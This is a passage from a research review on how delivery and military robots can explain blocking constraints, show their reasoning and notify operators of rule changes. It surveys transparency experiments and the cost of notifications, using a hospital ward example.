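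The researchers checked 100 questions, and the chat system had correctly identified what people were asking in 91 of them. They did not measure whether its final explanations were accurate. That matters for robots because Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a language model without access to a robot's records may invent an answer. The researchers had also worked out every conflict in advance because the calculation is slow. A hospital could do this for a regular delivery with fixed rules, but would have to repeat the calculation after each change.

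Automatic diagnosis can save specialists work. In a test of *OptiChat* (2025), a program that explains optimisation models, experts took between 23 and 55 minutes to describe a model that had no solution and diagnose the reason. The program took less than a minute. Both had tools for finding the conflicting constraints, so much of the saving may have come from writing the description. A nurse using a robot would not have those tools or that much time.

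### Naming a rule and overriding it

The most serious objection to naming the blocking constraints is that people may switch off whichever is easiest. The deletion method treats the deadline, the speed limit and the ban alike, because dropping any of them makes the delivery possible. But without the deadline, lunch could arrive 30 seconds late, while without the speed limit, a robot could travel past patients at twice the permitted speed, and without the ban, it could enter an area that is closed for a good reason.

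*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* argues that a user should be able to override a robot's objection through a chain of command. But it also describes a robot guide dog that refuses its blind owner's command to go forward because it isn't safe. The owner can't see the danger, so an override would leave the decision to the one with less information. In *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications*, Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams want a robot to check the person's authority (also one of Briggs and Scheutz's conditions) and to give its reasons if it rejects the instruction.

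The deletion method can account for authority by treating constraints that the person may not change as fixed, like the map. If the nurse may change only the deadline, the only correction the software would offer her is to allow 90 seconds. It could still show the speed limit and the ban to explain why the delivery takes so long, but without a button to remove them. A ward manager with authority over area A would see a second option.

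The wording of a robot's response can also steer people towards a safe choice. *When Robots Say No* (2025) compares ways a robot could respond when a supervisor tells it to lift a crate heavier than the robot's rated capacity. It can obey, refuse and express concern, or refuse and propose an alternative. For the delivery, the robot could say "I can bring the tray in 90 seconds", which would give the nurse a useful option without suggesting that she lift the speed limit.

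Hiding the reason doesn't prevent unsafe overrides either. The fire chief didn't know what was stopping the robot, so he switched off its entire safe mode and drove it through Plexiglas. An operator who knows which constraint is responsible can at least ask for an exception to that one and leave the others in force. One incident can't show how often operators would be so careful, and neither can the planning experiment by Fouilhé and colleagues, because participants who dropped the wrong goal lost only points and part of a bonus payment.

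## Does seeing constraints and reasons improve situation awareness?

Naming the constraint that stopped a robot helps only if it improves the operator's understanding of the situation. Johnson and colleagues expected readable constraints to have this effect but did not measure it. Researchers have since run many experiments, more than half of them on military tasks, in which people saw different amounts of information about what a machine was doing and why. The extra information often helped people judge the machine's advice, but it improved their situation awareness less reliably. The experiments rarely tested constraints by themselves.

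### What each level of the model shows

Many of these experiments use the three-level display model by Chen and colleagues, known as the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. An agent here is a robot or program that can act with some independence. For the robot at the ward door, the three levels might read:

- **Level 1, state and plans:** "Taking lunch to the ward. Waiting at the door."
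- **Level 2, reasoning and constraints:** "Robots may not enter during cleaning."
- **Level 3, projections and uncertainty:** "Cleaning should end in ten minutes but may take longer."

Constraints are only one part of level 2. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, quotes the model's full list, which also includes resource limits, feasibility, risk, trade-offs between alternatives and past performance. For example, a robot that reports taking a longer route because it is flatter is giving a level 2 explanation that involves no rule. If people understand a robot better with a level 2 display, any of these kinds of information could be responsible.

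A display doesn't have to include every level. Chen and colleagues suggested that an operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its expected result, which would leave out the constraints. Bhaskara noted in 2017 that nobody had tested this idea. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) later proposed an update in which people and machines inform each other, but this has little bearing on constraints that the robot's software already contains.

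### Measuring what an operator knows

Researchers measure situation awareness mainly in two ways. One is to pause a simulation, ask people questions about it and check their answers against what was really happening. The best-known version is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The other is to ask people to rate their own awareness, as in the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART).

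Probes and self-ratings can disagree because people don't know what they have missed. A nurse who is certain that the robot has broken down may rate her awareness highly but give the wrong reason when asked why it stopped. After reading the ward's rules, she may answer correctly but rate herself lower, because she has learned how many rules she didn't know.

*Transparency for a Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent in a Manned–Unmanned Teaming Application* (Roth, Schulte and colleagues, 2020) tested an agent that helped a helicopter crew plan and carry out missions with several vehicles. It reported that a more transparent agent improved awareness and performance. *Design And Experimental Validation Of Transparent Behavior For A Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent* (Brand, Ebersoldt and colleagues, 2018) had also reported better awareness with an agent of this kind.

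Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, describe what appears to be the experiment by Roth and colleagues. They report that awareness improved on the SAGAT questions but not in the SART ratings, and suggest that SART may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself.

Probes cover only what the researchers thought to ask, and some test memory more than understanding. A good probe for the nurse would be "What will the robot do when the cleaners leave?", because she could not answer it by repeating words from the display.

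### The robot squad member

In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) used probes to compare three displays. They randomly assigned 45 college students to the displays, 15 to each. The students watched a map on which a small unmanned vehicle followed a set path alongside a squad of soldiers. They could not control the vehicle and only had to understand what was happening to it.

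In all three displays, icons for the vehicle's battery, communications, perception and mechanical condition turned green, yellow or red. One group saw only these icons. A second group also saw zones on the map that affected the vehicle, such as rough or smooth terrain and areas where the enemy might fire shells. The third group saw all of this, plus the vehicle's projected condition at the end of the route and which zones were uncertain.

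The students answered eight questions 18 times each over six scenarios. These are the average scores on five of them:

| Question | Icons | Icons and zones | Icons, zones and projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which resources are currently green? | 92% | 86% | 87% |
| Which resources were last reduced? | 79% | 87% | 76% |
| When did the current status last change? | 60% | 63% | 64% |
| How many hazard zones are visible? | 61% | 88% | 89% |
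| Why were the resources reduced? | 31% | 86% | 79% |

The main comparison of all three groups used four questions that could be answered from any of the displays. The groups averaged 78.2%, 78.4% and 76.0%. A test of the four scores together found a statistically significant difference (p = 0.014), but follow-up comparisons found no significant difference between any two displays. The two fuller displays also did not differ significantly across six questions (p = 0.978).

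The last row of the table shows that only people who saw the zones could usually explain why the vehicle's condition had worsened. This is not strong support for the 2006 argument, because the display with only icons did not contain the reason, so the correct answer for that group was "I don't know". Boyce and colleagues decided that it would be unfair to include this question in the main comparison, although it is the one closest to what the nurse needs to know. They also left it out when comparing the two fuller displays, because the answers were too closely correlated with those to another question.

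If "I don't know" was the correct answer for the group that saw only icons, the low score means that its members usually gave a reason they could not have seen. A nurse without access to the ward's rules might also guess, and then act on the guess.

The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. With 15 people per display, a comparison of two displays would reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, which is roughly 11 percentage points for the question about green resources. Boyce and colleagues said the results were better treated as a pilot study.

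Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues later tested four displays with a similar simulated vehicle. Bhaskara reports that adding the vehicle's reasoning to the basic information did not significantly improve awareness at any level. When the researchers also added predicted outcomes, comprehension was better than with basic information and reasoning alone, and projection was better than with either of the simpler displays. When they added uncertainty information as well, the scores were no longer significantly higher than those for the simpler displays. The scores with and without uncertainty information did not differ significantly, though Bhaskara took the result as a sign that too much information can hurt.

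These results cast some doubt on the fourth premise of the 2006 argument, because constraints belong to the reasoning level. They suggest that the nurse might learn more from "Cleaning should end in ten minutes" than from the rule that keeps robots out. But the experiment displayed reasoning as an icon that represented the vehicle's motives, such as saving time. A rule that stops a robot completely might matter more to an operator than a preference for saving time.

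### Professionals and the question "why"

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched three databases for experiments published between 2000 and January 2021, and 17 met their criteria. Only nine measured situation awareness, with mixed results. Twelve of the 17 tested people without expertise in the task, usually students or local residents, who may need different explanations from experienced operators.

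Skraaning and Jamieson's experiments, which the review covers, tested licensed nuclear control room operators. In one experiment, the system's feedback identified which equipment had failed but not why, and the operators' awareness did not improve. In another, spoken messages gave both the failure and its cause, and operators rated their awareness higher than with messages about the failure alone or with no spoken messages. This is more direct evidence for the value of giving reasons than the squad vehicle studies provide. However, the operators rated their own awareness using SART, so the messages may have made them more confident without making them better informed.

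More recently, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings (*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*). Van de Merwe's 2024 dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, includes this research and reports that transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload.

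### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

The evidence is stronger for task performance, especially when a person has to accept or reject an agent's proposal. One such experiment was part of IMPACT, a US military project on planning for groups of unmanned vehicles. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) had participants complete eight missions with each of three displays. In each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered a backup.

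The recommended plan was right in five of the eight missions. In the other three, outside information that the participant had to consider, such as what the commander wanted, made it wrong. The basic display showed only the plans. A fuller one added reasons, including the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities, and the fullest added uncertainties, such as how fog might affect speed.

Bhaskara gives the percentages for the two fuller displays and the size of the improvements. The other figures in this table, marked "about", follow from those:

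| Display | Accepted a correct recommendation | Rejected a wrong recommendation | Right decision over eight missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | About 76% | About 55% | About 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | About 80% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | About 86% |

Seeing the agent's reasons helped people tell its correct recommendations from its wrong ones. If the reasons had only made the agent more persuasive, people would have accepted more of both. Adding uncertainty information helped mainly with rejecting bad plans.

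In these missions, the person had to apply a requirement that the agent's plan did not meet, much as the Global Hawk's crew would have known that 155 knots was too fast for taxiing. A person who sees what the agent has considered can notice what it has left out. A ward manager reading a robot's constraints might notice that nobody has entered the cleaning rule, although missing items are easy to overlook.

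Mercado and colleagues measured performance, trust and workload but not situation awareness. Of the six experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review that asked people to respond to an agent's proposals, only one measured awareness. There is therefore very little evidence about awareness in these tasks, even though they provide some of the best evidence for better decisions. People can sometimes choose the better of two plans by comparing a few figures, without understanding much else about the situation.

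Information that improves awareness may not improve performance. Predicted outcomes improved awareness of the squad vehicle. But in a 2015 experiment by Wright, Chen and colleagues, people chose routes for a team of soldiers and a robot, and predictions did not reduce fuel use. Bhaskara reports that participants used less fuel when they saw reasons than when they saw only basic information, but those who also saw predictions used more fuel than those who saw reasons alone.

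### When an extra detail encourages complacency

Someone who reads an agent's explanation may feel that the agent has done the checking. Wright (2016), in *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, studied this problem in two experiments with a simulated convoy of three vehicles. An agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes, some wrong, and participants decided whether to accept them. Wright treated accepting a wrong recommendation as a sign of complacency.

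Each participant saw one of three types of message. The shortest gave only the agent's recommendation to change the convoy's path. The middle version added a reason, such as dense fog in the area. The longest also gave the time since the agent had received the report, such as one hour.

In the first experiment, participants had information about events on their current route but not on the alternative. Those who saw a reason accepted fewer wrong recommendations than those who saw no reason. According to Bhaskara, participants who also saw the time of the report accepted significantly more wrong recommendations than those who saw only the reason, and their results did not differ significantly from those of participants who saw no reason.

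The researchers did not intend the time to suggest how confident the agent was, but people seem to have been unsure how to interpret it. A report of fog from an hour ago could mean that the fog has lasted an hour or that it has had an hour to clear. A notice saying "Ward closed to robots, set at 07:40" could confuse the nurse in a similar way, but she would know what to expect if it said "Closed until 08:30".

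In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and they rejected more of the agent's recommendations, whichever messages they saw. Seeing the reason made little difference to complacency and did not improve awareness or trust. Adding the time again seemed to encourage complacency. An operator who can already see the relevant facts may gain little from an explanation. For example, a nurse looking at a wet floor and a mop may not need the robot to mention cleaning, though she would still need to know that a rule connects cleaning with robots.

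### Trust and workload

An explanation can improve people's decisions without increasing their trust. In the convoy results that Bhaskara reviewed, people who saw the reason without the time accepted the fewest wrong recommendations but gave the agent the lowest trust scores. Those who saw the time trusted it significantly more and accepted more of its mistakes, so trust scores alone would have been a poor basis for choosing a display.

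Boyce and colleagues found that average trust on one scale rose from 57.2 to 60.7 among students who saw the zones without projections, while it fell slightly in the other two groups. This difference in how trust changed was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045) and did not appear on a second trust scale. Higher trust is also an improvement only if people had trusted the machine too little before.

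Most experiments have found no increase in workload when operators are given extra information. Mercado and colleagues found that neither workload nor response time rose with transparency. Boyce and colleagues recorded average workload scores of 38 with icons only, 37 with zones added and 41 with projections as well, and these did not differ significantly. Only two studies in the 2022 review reported an increase. In one, people looked at the display for longer, and in the other they may have felt the effort of reading more text.

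*Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions* describes two opposing effects that could explain these results. Telling people the cause of a problem saves them the effort of guessing, but a long explanation takes effort to process. At the ward door, one sentence about cleaning could save the nurse from checking the wheels and sensors, while showing her all forty policies would give her more to read.

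Workload can also stay the same because people ignore the additional information. Boyce and colleagues asked students which parts of the display they had used or found useful. Eleven of the 15 who saw icons and zones named the zones. Of the 15 who had the fullest display, which added projections, 12 named the basic icons, only three named the zones, and none named the projected icons.

### Have researchers tested constraints on their own?

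None of these experiments isolated the effect of showing operators the rules a robot had to follow. Boyce and colleagues came closest when they added only the zones to the basic display. But the zones marked terrain and other conditions that could help or harm the vehicle, not places it was forbidden to enter. The vehicle also followed a set path, so the zones could explain a change in its condition but not a decision to stop or turn.

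In two experiments by T. Chen, Campbell and colleagues, summarised in the 2022 review, operators received information about what unmanned aircraft could do. For example, an aircraft might send the operator a request to control its altitude and speed while it followed its own flight path. The operators' awareness improved and their workload fell. This suggests that knowing a machine's limits can help, although these were limits on the aircraft's abilities rather than rules it had to follow.

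The experiments' design makes it harder to isolate the effect of showing constraints. All 17 studies that Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed compared less transparent displays with more transparent ones, which added information to what was already shown. A benefit from showing reasoning may therefore depend on the information already on the screen, and "reasoning" may include several kinds of explanation at once.

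A better test could compare four displays for a delivery robot: its status alone, its status with the relevant constraint, its status with other reasons, and all three together. The robot would sometimes stop because of a rule and sometimes because of a high sill, a more urgent job or a broken sensor. Researchers could ask people why it had stopped and what it would do next, and record how they responded to the stop. The test needs the other causes because people who have just read a list of rules might blame a rule for every stop.

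### Explaining before the task or during it

The main objection to showing constraints and reasons during a task is that they compete with the task for attention. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the strongest evidence for this. The study tested 24 US Army aviators on a simulation with four subtasks and an automated system that could take over some of the work. A model of each aviator's workload determined when the system adapted.

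Each aviator completed four sessions. The display either showed the automation's state and reasons or left them out, and the automation either took over by itself or let the aviator choose. Showing the reasons increased workload and made the aviators worse at multitasking and monitoring the system. Their comprehension and projection were better when the display left the reasons out, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the 2006 argument.

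Letting the aviators choose when to hand over a task had a larger effect on awareness than the display. The effect size (η², which runs from 0 to 1) was 0.58 for the choice of handover and 0.29 for the display. The method of handover was also the main influence on trust, and showing reasons did not significantly increase it by itself. Vogl and colleagues recommended leaving reasons off the display by default and showing them only in suitable phases of a flight or when the pilot asks.

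Those results may not apply to a nurse with one stopped robot. The aviators had several tasks to do at once, while the nurse already has to attend to the robot, and a sentence explaining why it stopped is directly relevant to her next decision. Her situation is closer to theirs if she is supervising five robots while caring for patients.

Where information appears may matter as much as how much of it there is. In Skraaning and Jamieson's first two nuclear experiments, the display showed automatic activity next to the relevant equipment. Operators responded faster, detected more problems and reported lower workload. In their third experiment, separate displays described the work of an agent that ran the whole plant. Awareness and workload did not improve, and operators became worse at detecting problems and verifying information.

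Van de Merwe and colleagues suggested that the separate displays may have drawn attention away from the plant. The agent in the third experiment was also more complex, so the position of the information may not fully explain the results. Still, the results give designers a reason to put a constraint beside the robot's status or on its map, where the operator is already looking.

Defenders of readable constraints can reply that operators can learn them before the task. The nurse can't know before a delivery that a robot will stop at 8:14, but the cleaning rule may have been in force for months. The nurse could read it while planning the delivery and rehearse what happens when a robot arrives during cleaning. The cruise control research gives this reply some support, since drivers' initial mental models had a lasting influence on their situation awareness.

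The helicopter experiment also suggests how the two kinds of information could work together. According to the 2022 review, participants received the mission's constraints beforehand and then checked the agent's proposals for violations. With a more transparent display, they judged the proposals faster and did better on the awareness probes. Because every participant had the constraints, the experiment does not show how much knowing them beforehand contributed.

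The reply is plausible but untested, because none of these studies compared people who learned a set of constraints before a task with people who saw the same constraints only during it.

If the nurse had already rehearsed the cleaning rule, the message at the door could be as short as "Waiting for cleaning to finish", with the full rule available on request. This would fail if someone had changed the rule since then, because the message would remind her of the old rule.

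## Telling operators when a constraint changes

A nurse who learned the cleaning rule last month can predict what the robot will do only if the rule hasn't changed. If a manager has since extended the ban until the floor dries, the nurse will still expect the robot to enter when the cleaners leave, and she may think it has broken down when it doesn't. The new rule is in the list of policies, but she has no reason to look up a rule she thinks she knows.

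Johnson and colleagues expected change notices to solve this problem, and cited their demonstration for NASA as an example of notices keeping a person aware of the situation. The demonstration shows that software can send a notice at a useful moment, but it does not show that notices improve awareness. The best evidence on whether they do comes from experiments with simulated air defence.

### Four kinds of change

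Operators may need to know about a changed constraint, a changed mode, a failed task or a software update that alters behaviour. A useful notice contains different information in each case:

| Change | What the notice should contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | The new limit, the robots it covers, the reason, its start and end, and any current job it affects | "No robots in Ward 3 until 08:45 while the floor dries. Your delivery will wait at the door." |
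| Mode | The new mode, who or what changed it, and which commands now work differently | "Robot 2 is in manual mode because a porter took control. It will not stop for obstacles." |
| Failed task | The task, what stopped it, where the robot and its load are, and what the operator can do | "Robot 2 could not reach Ward 3 because the lift is out of order. The trays are on floor 1." |
| Software update | The situations in which the robot now acts differently, and any listed rule it now applies differently | "Since last night's update, robots stay 1 metre from beds. They may not fit between two beds." |

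People eventually notice a failed task, such as a lunch delivery that doesn't arrive, but a changed constraint may have no visible effect for weeks, until a robot meets the situation it covers. The notice also has to cover lifted constraints, because a nurse who doesn't know that the ban has ended may keep carrying the trays in herself.

A change of mode is more urgent to report because the operator's next command may have an unexpected effect. Researchers call this mode confusion and have long studied it in airline cockpits, where an autopilot can change mode without a new command from the pilot. Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* that an operator who misunderstands the mode may do the wrong thing or fail to act. The Hunter drone's pilot thought the autopilot was on and so failed to act.

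Software updates are the hardest changes to describe because a developer who retrains a model, unlike a manager who edits a policy, may know only how the test scores have changed. Retraining can also leave the wording of the rules unchanged, as it did for Jindal and colleagues. Telling an operator that the rules had not changed would then be true but useless.

An update that makes a machine safer can also surprise the person supervising it. After the crash in Tempe, Uber changed how its cars braked, so an operator returning to one of them needed to know that it might now brake suddenly where it previously would not have.

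### The astronaut's photograph

The NASA demonstration was a simulated exploration of Mars. An astronaut on an excursion had two robots nearby and asked one of them to take his picture. The robot was too far away to take it and had to move closer, but a policy barred it from moving because of an earlier task. The request failed, even though no policy covered photographs.

The failure triggered two obligations. The system had to notify the astronaut that the robot had not taken the picture, and the robot had to check that the astronaut approved of passing the job on, then try to pass it to someone or something else able to do it. The second robot took on the job. It beeped before it set off because a general obligation required it to warn before moving.

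The robots' own software only had to let them move, beep and take a picture. The operator had written everything else as policies, including the notice, the request for approval and the warning.

However, the demonstration is incomplete evidence for change notices, because the astronaut was notified about a failed task but not about the ban on movement when it came into force. He found out that something was wrong only by asking for a photograph. Johnson and colleagues also don't give the wording of the notice, so it is unclear whether he learned that a ban was the reason for the failure. If he learned only that the robot had failed, he was in the same position as the nurse at the doorway.

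Waiting to tell operators about a constraint until it blocks a task has some merit. The astronaut spent no time reading about a ban that might never have affected him, and the notice was relevant to what he was doing when it arrived. It came too late, though, for him to plan around the ban. That hardly matters for a photograph when a second robot is standing by, but it matters much more if a nurse learns at the ward door that a robot carrying medicine can't go in for another 45 minutes.

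In a project for the Office of Naval Research, the same group tried notifying the operator before a change. One person supervised four robots that were looking for a clear lane for a landing craft. If the robots lost communications, the network software could move some of them to restore the link. Because a robot leaving its task might alarm the supervisor or interfere with the mission, the researchers wrote a policy that required the supervisor's approval first. A request for approval prevents the surprise, but unlike a notice, it makes the robot wait for an answer.

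### Two people and five robots on a pier

The group's fullest trial of notices was an outdoor exercise on a Navy pier, where two people and five robots searched for an intruder. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues describe it in *Policy Management across Multiple Platforms and Application Domains*. A commander, working from a remote station with no direct view of the pier, divided the searchers into two teams and appointed their leaders. The second person, called the lieutenant, wore a head-mounted display and led one team on the pier. A robot led the other team.

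The reasoning behind the policies came from research on how people work together. *Policy-Based Coordination in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Bradshaw, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) argued that partners need common ground, meaning shared knowledge and assumptions about the work. They maintain it partly by telling one another about changes that someone may have missed. For example, everyone on the team should be notified if a shared goal becomes impossible or irrelevant. *Progress Appraisal as a Challenging Element of Coordination* (Feltovich, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2008) explains that partners may also need to judge how far others have got so that they can adjust their own work.

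On the pier, policies required the robots to report these events:

| Event | Who had to receive the report |
|---|---|
| The robot accepts a request | The person or robot that made it |
| The robot completes, abandons or fails at a requested task | The person or robot that made the request |
| Someone above the team leader gives the robot a task | The team leader |
| The robot starts or finishes a task on its own initiative | The team leader |

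The group waived some of these reports to save time. A robot did not have to acknowledge a remote driving command, because the person could see it start to move. It did not have to acknowledge a question either, because its answer was acknowledgement enough. It also did not have to report that it had completed a driving command, but it still had to report if it failed to carry one out.

Under these policies, a commander who had sent a robot to the far end of the pier and heard nothing could assume that it was still on its way, since it would have reported arriving or getting stuck. But a robot that had lost its radio link would also be silent. The network software used in the exercise partly addressed this problem, because it could detect a lost connection and move another robot to restore it.

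The commander could also add a reporting rule during the search. After sending the teams to block the two escape routes, the commander used a voice command to create a policy requiring each team leader to report when the team was in position.

None of the standing policies specifically required a report when a constraint changed. The robots' acknowledgements came closest. When the commander assigned robots to teams, this changed whose orders they could obey but not how they looked, so their acknowledgements were the only sign that the change had taken effect.

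The lieutenant learned of one limit only when he tried to use a robot that was not on his team and the software blocked the command. He asked the commander, who moved the robot to his team, and they caught the intruder. The exercise shows that a small group can work with automatic reports on real robots. But the researchers did not compare this search with one that had fewer reports, or test what either person knew during it, so it can't show that the reports improved situation awareness.

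### What people miss when they look away

Operators need change notices because they often miss changes, particularly after an interruption. Most displays make this worse by showing only the current situation, as Smallman and St. John observe in *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*. A person coming back to the display has to work out what it looked like before.

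St. John, Smallman and Manes tested several ways of helping in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*. They asked 35 people to watch a simulated map of about 50 aircraft around a warship and report significant changes, such as an aircraft losing height suddenly or turning towards the ship. Each person completed three 15-minute scenarios with an average of 36 changes. The screen went blank five times in each scenario, three times for 30 seconds and twice for two minutes, while the aircraft kept moving.

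The researchers randomly assigned the participants to five displays:

| Display | What it added to the current map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Map only | Nothing | Slow responses, many misses |
| Replay | The missed period at 20 times normal speed | No fewer misses than the map alone |
| Replay with markers | Red triangles on changed aircraft during the replay | Fewer misses than plain replay |
| Lasting markers | Red triangles that stayed until the person reported the change | Few misses, but the most errors |
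| Change table | The time, the aircraft and a short description of each change | Fastest responses, no misses, fewest errors |

People with the change table took an average of ten seconds to report a change that had happened during an interruption, compared with 23 seconds for people with only the map. Those with the table also rated their workload lower than people with only the map or either kind of replay did.

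The lasting triangle markers drew attention to the right aircraft, so people missed few changes. But the triangles did not show what had changed, and people often guessed wrongly. A red dot beside Ward 3 on a hospital display might have the same effect. The nurse would know that something about the ward had changed, but might guess that it had closed when it had just reopened.

People missed more changes when the triangles appeared only during a replay than they did with the other kind of marker. This suggests that a notice should stay visible until the operator has dealt with it.

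Plain replay also shows that users can like a tool that doesn't help them. When St. John and colleagues separated easy changes from difficult ones, people with plain replay were slower than those with no help at all, because watching the replay took time. Yet they used it about 30 times in each scenario and did not use it less as the experiment went on. Operators who ask for more notices could likewise be asking for something that doesn't help them.

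These results are the strongest support for the second half of the fourth premise, though they come from an easier setting than a hospital. The participants had nothing to do except report changes. The software could also identify exactly which changes counted, so the table contained no false alarms. Finally, every change was in principle visible on the map or in the aircraft's data, whereas a new rule has no visible sign.

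### When a list of changes gets in the way

Most operators have other work to do, and a later experiment found that a change table could do harm in that situation. In *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment*, Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues (2015) gave 62 students a simulated naval task. The students had to classify each aircraft as hostile, uncertain or harmless, judge how soon the hostile ones would reach the ship, and fire missiles at them. Twenty students had a change table based on the one by St. John and colleagues, 21 had a timeline of approaching aircraft, and 21 had neither.

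After an interruption, the students with the change table took longer to resume work than those with no aid, made slow decisions for longer, and defended the ship less effectively. The timeline caused the same problems. Eye tracking suggested that students without an aid took in more of the display, while the others may have focused too narrowly because they had too much to do.

In an earlier experiment with this kind of simulation, a simplified change table improved situation awareness, and people judged their own awareness more accurately. A list of changes can therefore improve what people know while making them worse at their jobs. This weakens the 2006 argument, which treats awareness as a means to controlling the robot, even if its claim about awareness is correct.

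The number of aircraft may also help explain why the two experiments disagree. St. John and colleagues showed about 50 at once, too many to check one by one after an interruption. Hodgetts and colleagues showed at most ten, and looking at so few may have been quicker than reading about them.

If that explanation is right, a supervisor whose only job is to watch 50 warehouse robots would benefit from a change table, while a nurse with four robots and a ward full of patients might do better without one. This is still a guess, because neither experiment varied the number of aircraft. The nurse still needs to be told about a new rule, since she can't see it by looking at her robots, but the notice should take very little of her attention.

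### Twenty minutes in every hour

An operator who receives *r* notices an hour from each of *n* robots spends *n* × *r* × *c* seconds an hour on them, where *c* is the number of seconds each notice takes. That includes the time to read the notice, decide what to do and return to the interrupted job. If four robots each send 15 notices an hour and each notice takes 20 seconds, the operator spends 4 × 15 × 20 = 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes, of every hour on notices. At the same rates, notices from 12 robots would take the whole hour.

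The 20 seconds is an assumption, but it is plausible because people with the change table needed ten seconds for each change they had missed, even though they had no patients to return to.

An hourly total also doesn't show how the notices are spaced. At sixty an hour, they would average one a minute, so the nurse would rarely have two minutes without an interruption. Some would arrive together, because one event can affect every robot. If cleaning starts at eight and all four robots send a notice, she has 80 seconds of reading to do at once. The software could combine the four into one notice about the ward.

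A filter can reduce the load much further. If one notice in ten affects a current task and the software shows only those, the nurse receives six an hour and spends two minutes in total on them.

### What a filter can miss

No real filter would pick exactly the right six. Suppose a filter catches 95% of the notices that matter and wrongly lets through 5% of the other 54. The nurse then sees about eight notices an hour, which take just under three minutes. But the filter hides two or three notices that matter in an eight-hour shift.

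The hospital could make the filter less strict. If it caught 99% of the notices that matter and let through 20% of the rest, the nurse would see about 17 an hour and spend five to six minutes on them. The filter would hide an important notice about once every two shifts. The extra three minutes aren't worthwhile if the notices that would otherwise be hidden are about late lunches, but they might be if those notices are about a robot driving among patients without obstacle detection.

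Some changes are hard for even a very good filter to classify because they matter only in combination. In the delivery with a 60-second deadline, one route is 20 metres long and passes through area A, and the other is 45 metres long. Suppose that at nine o'clock someone lowers the speed limit from 1 metre per second to 0.5. The robot can still reach the ward through A in 40 seconds, so the filter treats the change as irrelevant. At ten o'clock someone closes A, and the robot will miss the deadline because the other route now takes 90 seconds.

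The filter would notify the nurse about the closure because it made the delivery impossible. But at the old speed limit, the robot could have taken the longer route in 45 seconds. She might ask for A to reopen without knowing that the speed limit change, which the filter hid from her an hour earlier, was also responsible. To avoid this, the software would have to find the whole minimal conflicting set and include every recent change to any of its members in the notification.

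A filter based on current tasks also leaves out changes that affect later ones. A rule that closes the service lift at two o'clock doesn't affect the lunch delivery, but the nurse may be planning to send medicine at half past two. If she hasn't entered that job, the software can't take it into account.

Relaxed constraints are also easy to overlook. When someone lifts a speed limit, every current delivery remains possible, so a filter for blocked tasks would not send a notice. But the people in the corridor may need to know that robots will now pass them at twice the speed.

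### Alerts and logs

Recording constraint changes in a log instead of sending alerts would avoid interrupting operators, but they would see a change only when they opened the log. A nurse who thinks she knows the cleaning rule would have no reason to do so.

The experiments don't settle which is better. The change table that St. John and colleagues tested combined both. It made a popping sound whenever it added a row, so their results can't show how people would have done with a silent table.

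A hospital could reasonably use alerts for changes that stop a task already under way or remove a protection from people near the robot, and record all other changes in a log. A nurse needs to know immediately if safe mode has switched off, for example. US aviation regulations that Mavridou and colleagues included in their study require warnings to use at least two of sight, hearing and touch, which helps when a person is looking elsewhere. Using such warnings for every changed rule would be too disruptive on a ward.

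The operator then needs to see the log when it is useful. She could read the changes since the previous shift when taking over. The software could also show any recent changes that affect a command when she gives it. When the nurse sends a robot to Ward 3, for example, she could see that the ban now lasts until the floor is dry. This would take her a few seconds when she is already thinking about the ward, and it would work even if the filter had screened out the change earlier. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement with robot constraints.

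Sending each notice to fewer people reduces the load further. On the pier, the whole team usually received notice of a problem, but some notices went only to the leader. The KAoS software could also address a notice to a role, such as the supply clerk, and look up who held that role at the time. A hospital could send notices to whoever is in charge of the ward's deliveries, so they don't go to a nurse who has gone home. This works only if staff update the roles when they change shifts.

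### What standards and laws require

Some technical standards already require systems to notify operators of changes, mostly changes of mode. A NASA standard requires an automated or robotic system to notify the operator when a safety-critical operation changes mode. Because the rule applies only to safety-critical operations, it would cover a robot that switches off its obstacle detection, but probably not one that starts using a different lift.

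Requirements for notices of mode changes are rare. Mavridou and colleagues collected 361 requirements for teams of people and robots from 14 standards, regulations and research publications, and classified ten as requirements for such notices. To check their categories, they collected another 448 requirements from 19 other sources and found six more of this kind. Three of the six concerned social and service robots, two defence and one manufacturing. None came from healthcare, although healthcare supplied 76 of the 448.

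Their 21 detailed categories do not include one for changed constraints. A rule about such changes could fit under another category, such as visibility of system status, which had 35 requirements in the first collection and 40 in the second. The counts depend on which documents the researchers chose, and one requirement in a widely used standard may affect more robots than ten in research papers. Still, someone writing a specification from these sources could easily leave out a rule about changed constraints.

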